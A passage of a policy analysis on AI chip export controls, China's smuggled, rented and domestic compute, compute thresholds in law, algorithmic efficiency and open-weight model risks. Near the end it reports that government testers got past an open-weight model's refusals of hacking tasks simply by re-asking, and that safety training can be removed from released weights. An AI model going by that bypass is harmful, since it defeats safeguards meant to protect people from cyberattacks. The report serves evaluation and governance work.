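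Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino tried to check the total from the demand side, by estimating how much computing China's AI services need. He did not know Zakaria's result until he had finished. ChinaTalk published his calculation the next day:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendations, surveillance and other inference keep about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so inference needs about 431,000 H100e.
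3. Training takes another 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000.
4. About 20 percent of all the chips China owns or rents are working at a given moment, and the rest are in transit, being installed, idle between training runs or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

The match with Zakaria's 2.8 million depends on the 20 percent Corvino used in the last step, which he took from conversations and from figures others had proposed. At 25 percent the answer would be 2.2 million, and over his full range of 10 to 30 percent it runs from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The first step could be well off too, because military AI and parts of the surveillance system leave almost no public trace. The demand-side evidence does support a more modest conclusion, that Chinese companies may have plenty of compute for running models but still lack enough of the best chips to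 train new ones quickly.

### Chips made in China

Huawei makes most of China's own AI compute. Zakaria estimates that it has supplied about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, which together equal about 700,000 H100e. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller designers account for the other 200,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) gives a similar count of Huawei chips, with 507,000 units for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025.

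The export controls slow this industry at two points. One is the machines that make the chips. Since ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China, the foundry SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns with older equipment, in more steps and with more chances for error. Errors matter most for large chips. In a standard textbook model, the share of chips that come out without a defect is

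yield = e^(−*D* × *A*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the chip. With 0.3 defects per square centimeter, a phone processor of one square centimeter comes out right 74 percent of the time. An AI processor of six square centimeters does so only 17 percent of the time. These are illustrative numbers, not SMIC's, but they explain why SemiAnalysis found SMIC giving a fairly small part of its capacity to Ascend chips. Phone processors made better business sense.

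High-bandwidth memory is the other limit, and Epoch AI now considers it the main one. Chinese buyers have been using stacks they bought before the December 2024 controls, and Chinese memory makers have begun to supply replacements. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR carries 128 gigabytes of Chinese-made memory. Supply is still short, and Forkast (2026) reports that Huawei may struggle to make even a million Ascend chips this year without more foreign memory.

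Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But its share of world output is falling. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half the performance of the four-year-old H100, and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could drop to around 1 percent by 2028.

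*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result with deliberately generous assumptions. It supposed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which would amount to 5, 4 and 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power in those years. If Huawei makes fewer than a million chips in 2026, as Forkast suggests it may, that year's figure would be nearer 2 percent.

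Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips on 170 megawatts. The largest site in the world had already passed that size in September 2024, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is now about fourteen times as large.

Some of this domestic compute may need to be counted as leaked instead. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, claims without giving evidence that the 910C's processor dies and memory were all imported, and that TSMC made the dies although it was not supposed to supply Huawei. If this is true, the 500,000 H100e that Zakaria attributes to the 910C are weak evidence of what China can make alone.

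The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can train on Chinese chips when they have to, at a higher cost.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that exempted recommender systems was mainly meant to close the rental gap. BIS released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data center if they know that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for a restricted company. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in American export rules. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters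 in China, Macau or one of more than 20 other countries under an American arms embargo.

Whether the export rule applies depends on who ends up with the computing power, not on who signs the contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to it. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese because its parent company is Chinese.

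The threshold sounds large but is fairly small. For the H100, TPP equals trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number:

H100 = 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports TechCrunch's figure of 750 chips. They fit in 94 standard servers that draw about one megawatt, less than a hundredth of the power used by the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier hypothetical. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, on chips with about the arithmetic speed of an H100. At that rate, 750 chips could still do the same training in about 3,700 hours, or five months. The true time would be longer because DeepSeek's figure leaves out failed runs and experiments, and Corvino suspects it is too low.

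WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. Even the Biden rule that would have capped India's chip imports, which BIS has now formally withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a license.

BIS expects exporters to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Exporters must obtain and keep records of how the foreign data center screens its own customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS had already applied KYC duties to the chips it allows into China, and the January 2026 rule behind its H200 decision required recipients to screen out unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

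Some duties continue after the sale. If a data center in Johor buys chips for local customers and two years later rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its authorization. According to the National Law Review, this requirement applies to whoever owns or operates the chips at the time. Exporters must tell their customers about it. Data centers that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a license to continue.

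BIS also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to all buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil except those with American headquarters, because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries. Suppliers of the exempt buyers must still send BIS monthly reports on what they shipped and to whom. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now need licenses of this kind. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

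The rule is fairly close to what Heim, Fist and their coauthors proposed, because it makes data centers a source of information about who uses large amounts of compute. It also covers the largest item in Zakaria's table. If BIS refused most of the licenses, Chinese companies could lose much of a million H100e, which is more than Epoch AI's median for everything smuggled.

Several things could prevent this. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not said what it will weigh. It will presume that direct sales to China should be denied, except for some weaker chips, but it has adopted no such presumption for rentals. Because the license applies to hardware that goes abroad, computing power that a Chinese company rents inside the United States appears to fall outside the rule.

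The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes some of BIS's claims about earlier rental arrangements as contestable. A data center that loses its main customer will have good reason to test these points in court.

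### Checks built into chips

The November rule relies on paperwork. Many advocates of chip controls would like some of the evidence to come from the chips themselves, starting with their location.

A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a request to a chip, the chip returns a response signed with a key that only it holds, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a response that takes 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometers (the signal travels both ways). Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Singapore is more than 2,000 kilometers from mainland China, so a server there could confirm that a chip in Johor had not gone to the mainland.

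The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. It was before Congress in April 2026, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* still listed it among proposed bills in July. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Location checks would help most against smuggling, and mainly for chips not yet sold. If a dealer sold one of these chips in China, the maker could notice that it had moved or stopped responding to the checks. The checks would not prevent rentals, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor is where it is supposed to be. Controlling rentals would require someone to know what the chip is being used for and by whom.

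*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such tools by how close they are to use. According to the paper, the billing records that Heim and colleagues wanted to use are available now, and know-your-customer (KYC) checks by cloud companies should be practical soon, although a provider sees only its own customers. In one set of tests, software recognized AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their activity.

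Chips that meter their own use are much further off. An H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the chip's control software can access them. One proposal would add up to 10,000 small security blocks to each chip. Each block would have its own computing allowance and would stop extending it when the license ran out. The blocks would have fewer than 40,000 transistors each and take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another proposal puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Nobody has built a working prototype of either. The report cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the feature, which would put such a system's arrival between about 2032 and 2034.

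### Large for China, small against world supply

Zakaria's figures suggest that smuggled and rented chips roughly doubled Chinese companies' computing power, to 2.8 million H100e from the 1.4 million they would have had otherwise. If the controls were meant to limit Chinese developers to chips they could buy legally or make, that is a serious failure.

Even with the leaks, China's developers have about a seventh of the world's compute. Judging by Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger, its median estimate for all the chips smuggled in two years is a little over half of what Colossus 2 alone holds. The smuggled chips are also less useful than their number suggests. They are probably scattered among many owners, and Nvidia would not service a large cluster built from them, although Zakaria thinks other engineers might be able to.

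Smuggling has grown along with the industry. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 159,000 H100e into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, a threefold increase, while the computing power sold worldwide grew about 2.5-fold a year. Part of the increase came from the temporary ban on the H20, which pushed buyers toward smuggled chips, and recent prosecutions may have reduced smuggling. Chinese chip production, by contrast, is falling behind. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei's memory shortage, closing the gaps in the controls would matter more in 2028 than it does now, because Chinese companies would have fewer domestic chips to fall back on.

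Four years after the first chip controls, Chinese developers are still short of the best chips, and their government has spent heavily on alternative production that amounts to a few percent of Nvidia's output. By comparison, the social network Parler found another host about five weeks after losing its old one.

Whether the share or the absolute amount of leaked computing power matters more depends on the purpose of the controls. A government that wants its own companies to stay ahead can accept a leak of 3 percent of world supply. Barnett's plan needs a stricter limit on leaks, measured in absolute terms, because it aims to stop anyone anywhere from training above a set limit. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 H100e is about the size of the world's largest AI site in June 2025. But those chips, spread over hundreds of owners, could not train a frontier model in the usual way.

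## Whether dangerous AI will keep needing large clusters

Scattered chips are a limited worry as long as training a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of them working together. Rules on chips constrain developers who need many, but they hardly affect one who needs 40, because 40 chips fill only five servers and many firms rent them by the hour. If such a developer could build the most dangerous kinds of AI, regulators would have as little leverage through hardware as they had over TheFacebook in 2004, when any hosting company could supply what the site needed.

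According to Barnett, a limit on training compute works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the limit are not dangerous. Better algorithms undermine both conditions, since they shrink the cluster a given model requires and improve the best model that fits under the limit.

### The thresholds now in law

Several governments have attached legal duties to an amount of training compute.

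| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
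| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government |

None of these laws bans training. The EU act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but its developer can try to show otherwise. The American order also required reports on any cluster with fast internal networking that was capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, so the cluster in the earlier hypothetical would have been right at the reporting threshold.

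*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU and the United States both relied on figures that developers reported, with no independent technical way to check them. Records of chip use could provide part of that check.

The thresholds are also fixed, while the compute used to train AI models keeps changing. The largest models use more every year, so a growing number of fairly ordinary ones cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. One group of researchers has therefore recommended raising it to 10²⁶, and the Commission has the power to change it, though the act gives no formula for doing so. But a given ability takes less compute every year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Lawmakers will want a higher number if they aim to supervise only the leading companies, and a lower one if they worry about a particular ability.

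### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given ability. If that amount falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *F* operations today will take *F* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. Published estimates of *g* range from about 2 to 60, partly because researchers measured different things.

The most widely used value is 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. The paper covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also from 2024 research.

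Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried again with newer models. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of everything else. Meta's Llama models gave them a value for *k*, because Meta had trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

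e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The value of *k* rests on only twelve models, in three generations. Taken separately, the generations would give values of 5, 4 and 20. Allowing for this and for noise in the data, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50, which includes the possibility of almost no progress.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of Barnett's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models, for a given growth in compute. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require knowing how well a developer in 2012 would have done with far more compute than anyone used then. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability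 that somebody has already reached. It is easier to observe, because later developers' compute and test scores are often known.

Scher grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. The weighted average was 57, which he rounds to 60. The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, so some of them plainly reflect noise. At one level, for example, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute, a drop too sudden to reflect progress across the field. After weighing other evidence, Scher guesses that the compute needed falls by a factor of 20 a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

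Catching up should be faster than leading because followers know that the goal is reachable, sometimes know how the leader got there, and can train on the output of the leader's model. They may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would exaggerate their progress. One critic in the comments thought Scher's method unreliable for several such reasons. The critic still forecast that the compute needed to match a model DeepSeek released in September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in the following year, which isn't far from Scher's 20-fold.

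Catch-up progress is more relevant to chip controls than frontier progress, because the fear is that people outside the few monitored companies will build what those companies have already built. Frontier progress matters more for how quickly the leaders advance.

In Epoch AI's newsletter post *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho weighs these studies and estimates algorithmic progress at a factor of 10 a year, with a range of 2 to 50. He treats the figure as a rough guess and doubts that "algorithmic" is the right name. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not that different. Better training data probably explains much of the gap.

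### Gains that come only with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest estimate and directly challenges the others. It compares small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with small LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

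Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 training budgets, where the switch to early Transformers would have given about a 350-fold gain. With the other innovations they could account for, the total gain since 2012 came to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At the small scales of their own experiments, all the innovations together gave less than a 100-fold gain.

A developer with a small cluster may benefit much less from algorithmic progress than one with a large cluster, which would help anyone who wants to control AI through chips. Past progress may also be a poor guide to the future. In one reconstruction, about 88 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes that developers have already made: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Starting from current methods, the compute needed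 for a given ability might fall slowly until somebody finds another change as important.

The weakness is the length of the extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10²³, five orders of magnitude further. They also left out progress since 2023, and either took figures for better data from other research or omitted them. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* still supports the general idea. It estimates that Transformers give a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, while some other innovations that depend on scale brought little benefit or did harm in tests.

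### When a 10²⁶ model fits on a few servers

Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the amount at which the California law applies. The time until a run *R* times smaller is enough is

*t* = ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g*).

For a tenfold fall at a factor of 3 a year, this gives 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or 2.1 years. The table repeats this calculation for five estimates and three run sizes. It gives each size as a number of H100s running for 100 days at a third of full speed, as in the earlier hypothetical. The middle size corresponds to the 750-chip threshold in the remote-access rule of November 2026.

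| Yearly fall in compute | Basis of the estimate | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough (3,500 H100s) | Years until 2.2 × 10²⁴ is enough (750 H100s) | Years until 10²³ is enough (35 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Small experiments, extrapolated | 3.1 | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Leading models, without distilled ones | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | Ho's informal guess for all training | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
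| 60-fold | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

A run of 10²³ FLOP would need five standard servers drawing about 50 kilowatts, an unremarkable load for a power company. Once the compute needed to match today's largest training runs falls a thousandfold, no rule about clusters would cover them. Estimates of how long that will take range from under two years to more than nine.

The calculations are based on steady progress that is equally large at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that gains are smaller for small runs, in which case the times in the last column are too short. The calculations also depend on new methods reaching everyone, which is doubtful when companies keep them secret, and they leave out the failed runs and experiments that come before a successful run.

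Other simplifications in the table make regulation look easier than it would be. The table counts H100s, but fewer of the newer chips are needed for the same work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines the two trends and concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's compute, or a large share from the start. AI systems may also speed up the research. The 10²⁶ FLOP figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much compute the first truly dangerous model will take.

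### The frontier moves too

The newest models are getting more expensive even as old abilities get cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, which is the middle estimate, and both trends start at 10²⁶ FLOP, then after two years the largest run uses 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would occupy about 870,000 H100s for 100 days. Matching the models that were newest at the start would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or fewer than 1,000 H100s for the same 100 days. A government that controls chips would have more control over the newest models than before, but almost none over models equal to those of two years earlier.

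How much this matters depends on the danger. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen remains just as dangerous when better models exist. Ho warns that soon after frontier companies first reach that level, novices could have enough compute to train such a model themselves. Controlling chips delays this by the time shown in the table, and governments can use the delay to stockpile vaccines or screen orders for DNA. In cyberattacks, by contrast, defenders can use newer models than the attackers, so keeping the newest models in a few monitored data centers could be useful for longer.

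A plan like Barnett's would stop the frontier from advancing, so it could not benefit from that advance. The largest permitted run would stay the same size while the compute needed to train a dangerous model kept falling, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research, as he proposes.

It is also uncertain how long frontier developers will keep needing larger clusters. Ho observes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. If this continued, leading companies would gain less from having the largest clusters, and the figures above would overstate how much chip controls constrain them.

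Chip controls might also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues expect that the effect could be substantial, because researchers have to test new ideas and some ideas show their value only in large runs. Barnett's earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), tested this with a catalog of innovations from openly published models. Restrictions on compute might slow progress, but even a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations in the catalog. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Such research would leave governments with less control than before.

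### Inference scaling, distillation and distributed training

Training thresholds measure the compute used to train a model. Users can add more afterward through inference scaling, which means letting the model reason at length before it answers, or running it many times on the same problem and keeping the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found no duty tied to inference in the EU act's threshold, the revoked American order or the UK's voluntary arrangements. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute to answer.

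There is evidence for a smaller difference than that hundredfold one, which is not a measurement. Ho's post cites an Epoch AI estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. By that estimate, a developer could keep a model just below the EU threshold and get results that used to require 10²⁶ FLOP.

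Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, shows how inference scaling affects the efficiency estimates. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate equivalent to a 40-fold fall in training compute per year. But Scher found that the newer model costs more to run because its long reasoning produces much more text, so some of the apparent saving in training moved to inference.

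Inference still requires chips, so governments keep some power over it. Running thousands of copies of a model on a hard problem takes a large cluster, and Barnett thinks such clusters would probably already be monitored. But many tasks need far less compute. Scher cites an experiment in which a language model produced working cyberexploits for about $24 each, work that a limit on clusters would not prevent.

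Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", also saves training compute in a way the thresholds mostly don't count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only the student's training shows a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, although training the teacher took as much compute as ever. According to the EU act's recitals, compute used to generate training data counts toward the threshold. That adds the compute used to run the teacher, which is usually much less than the compute used to train it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, though the legislature has since rewritten much of the act.

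Researchers disagree about whether to count distillation as progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their main analysis because they wanted to measure what a developer gets from its own training compute. Scher kept them, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. His choice makes more sense for a regulator, who has to deal with a model however it was trained.

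But distillation makes it cheaper to copy an ability that some model already has, and does not by itself extend the frontier. One reader of Scher's post argued that if distillation explained most of the catching up, the consequences for governance would be less serious, because somebody would still have had to pay for the first large run. A government that prevented that run would also prevent the copies. Once the original model exists, its owner can refuse access to competitors, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from its Claude models. A company that sells access to the public will find it harder to tell which customers are collecting training material.

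Developers may also spread a training run across many sites, each too small to fall under a rule about large clusters. Barnett thinks governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters too, which would mean inspecting more people.

### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States has used computer speed limits in export controls before. In the 1990s it required licenses to export high-performance computers to countries such as China, India and Russia if a machine exceeded a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, the limit for these countries was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. In August 2000 it rose to 28,000 for both, and in January 2002 President Bush announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000.

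*Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), counted seven revisions to the limit since 1993, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. An H100 performs about 5,000 times as many operations a second as even the final limit, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

Technical progress was the official reason for the increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) notes that a 1995 Stanford University study had already questioned whether the government could keep controlling such exports as computing advanced. The main difficulty was that buyers could link many slower machines that required no license instead of buying one fast one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective for this reason. Clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half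 times the new limit, and one of the clusters it pictured was at a research center in India.

Experts disagreed about how good a substitute these clusters were. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that the clusters were easier to build than to operate, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the work by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department, however, thought that clusters had made effective control impossible.

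The government also raised the limit before the market had caught up. It justified the 2002 increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only Unisys was making one as of May. Officials told GAO that the prediction came from industry representatives, and an association of computer exporters had asked for the change. Better processors made the old limits look outdated, but commercial pressure helped determine when the government raised them.

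The comparison with AI chips fails first on supply. The clusters of 2000 used ordinary processors available from many sellers around the world, while AI accelerators come almost entirely from one manufacturer. Linking home computers is a poor substitute if Plan A correctly estimates how many would be needed.

The controls also differ in what they count. The old limit applied to each machine, so a buyer could connect any number of machines that were each below it. The November 2026 rule counts all the computing power that a foreign data center provides to a restricted company. The EU, California and New York count the operations in a whole training run, regardless of which machines perform them.

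American presidents raised the computer limit about a thousandfold in about eight years, or roughly 2.4-fold a year. The compute used in the largest AI training runs is growing faster, at about fivefold a year, so lawmakers could raise a training threshold as quickly as the presidents raised the computer limit and still cover the leading developers. But each increase in the 1990s released machines that had needed a license a year or two before. A training threshold that rose with the frontier would likewise stop covering older abilities, while better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reproduce them.

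## Whether control of chips reaches harms from use

Chip controls act on people who build large AI systems or run them on a large scale. The harms that critics ascribe to social media came from billions of people using finished products every day, and no platform needed scarce hardware to cause them. AI can also do harm through everyday use, through a single user, or through a system that nobody outside its developer uses, so the reach of chip controls depends on which harm a government wants to prevent.

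### Many chips to train, a few to run

According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one takes a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer them in a little over two hours (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 8,000 seconds).

Barnett describes two ways to control a dangerous model that runs on so few chips. Monitors could try to detect forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or check that each chip ran only approved models. Either way, they would be inspecting what a great many people do with their own computers, which is much closer to the surveillance Vipra fears than registering a few hundred large sites would be.

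### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a filter when somebody finds a gap, or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

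Even an unpublished model is hard to get rid of. Barnett doubts that tamper-proof logs of a training run could prove that a developer had deleted every copy, because somebody could extract the weights by measuring the chips' physical behavior. The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief because it has the machines. If a developer shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

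Open weights also have benefits, which AISI lists alongside the risks. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

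AISI tested hacking ability separately. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst could manage to those that require more than ten years' experience. It also ran them on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and a model from almost seven months earlier on the network. AISI therefore estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

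CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, reached similar results for GLM-5.2. It placed the model's hacking ability on par with that of a closed model from February 2026, and its overall ability on par with that of one from December 2025. Other models do worse. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a British and American test on which Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2 percent against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, October 2026) gives the newest estimate, which covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Barry's estimate uses a different scale from AISI's, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap has widened again.

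These estimates have errors in both directions. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Someone who only wants to use a dangerous ability will care more about how soon a company publishes a model that has it than about how fast the compute needed for training falls. At the rates Barnett cites, that compute falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year, so in 0.9 to 3.5 years, 750 H100s running for 100 days could train a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If a company publishes a comparable model, everybody can use it within months without training anything.

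The value of a rule that only delays the spread of an ability therefore depends on what people can do in those months. AISI calls them preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Half a year is enough to fix a browser, but not enough for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years, or for most vaccines. The fastest vaccine program so far, for Covid-19, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's sequence to the first authorizations. Chip controls may have lengthened the lag, since many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and short of chips, but nobody knows how long it would have been without them.

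### Six cases

The table lists six ways in which AI could do harm, roughly in order of how many chips each involves at one time.

| Case | Chips needed | What control of chips can do | What else could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service with hundreds of millions of users | Very many, spread over several sites | Ration the service or shut it down | Product rules, audits, outside research |
| New frontier training run | 10,000 to 100,000, working together | Detect, delay or stop it | Safety testing before release |
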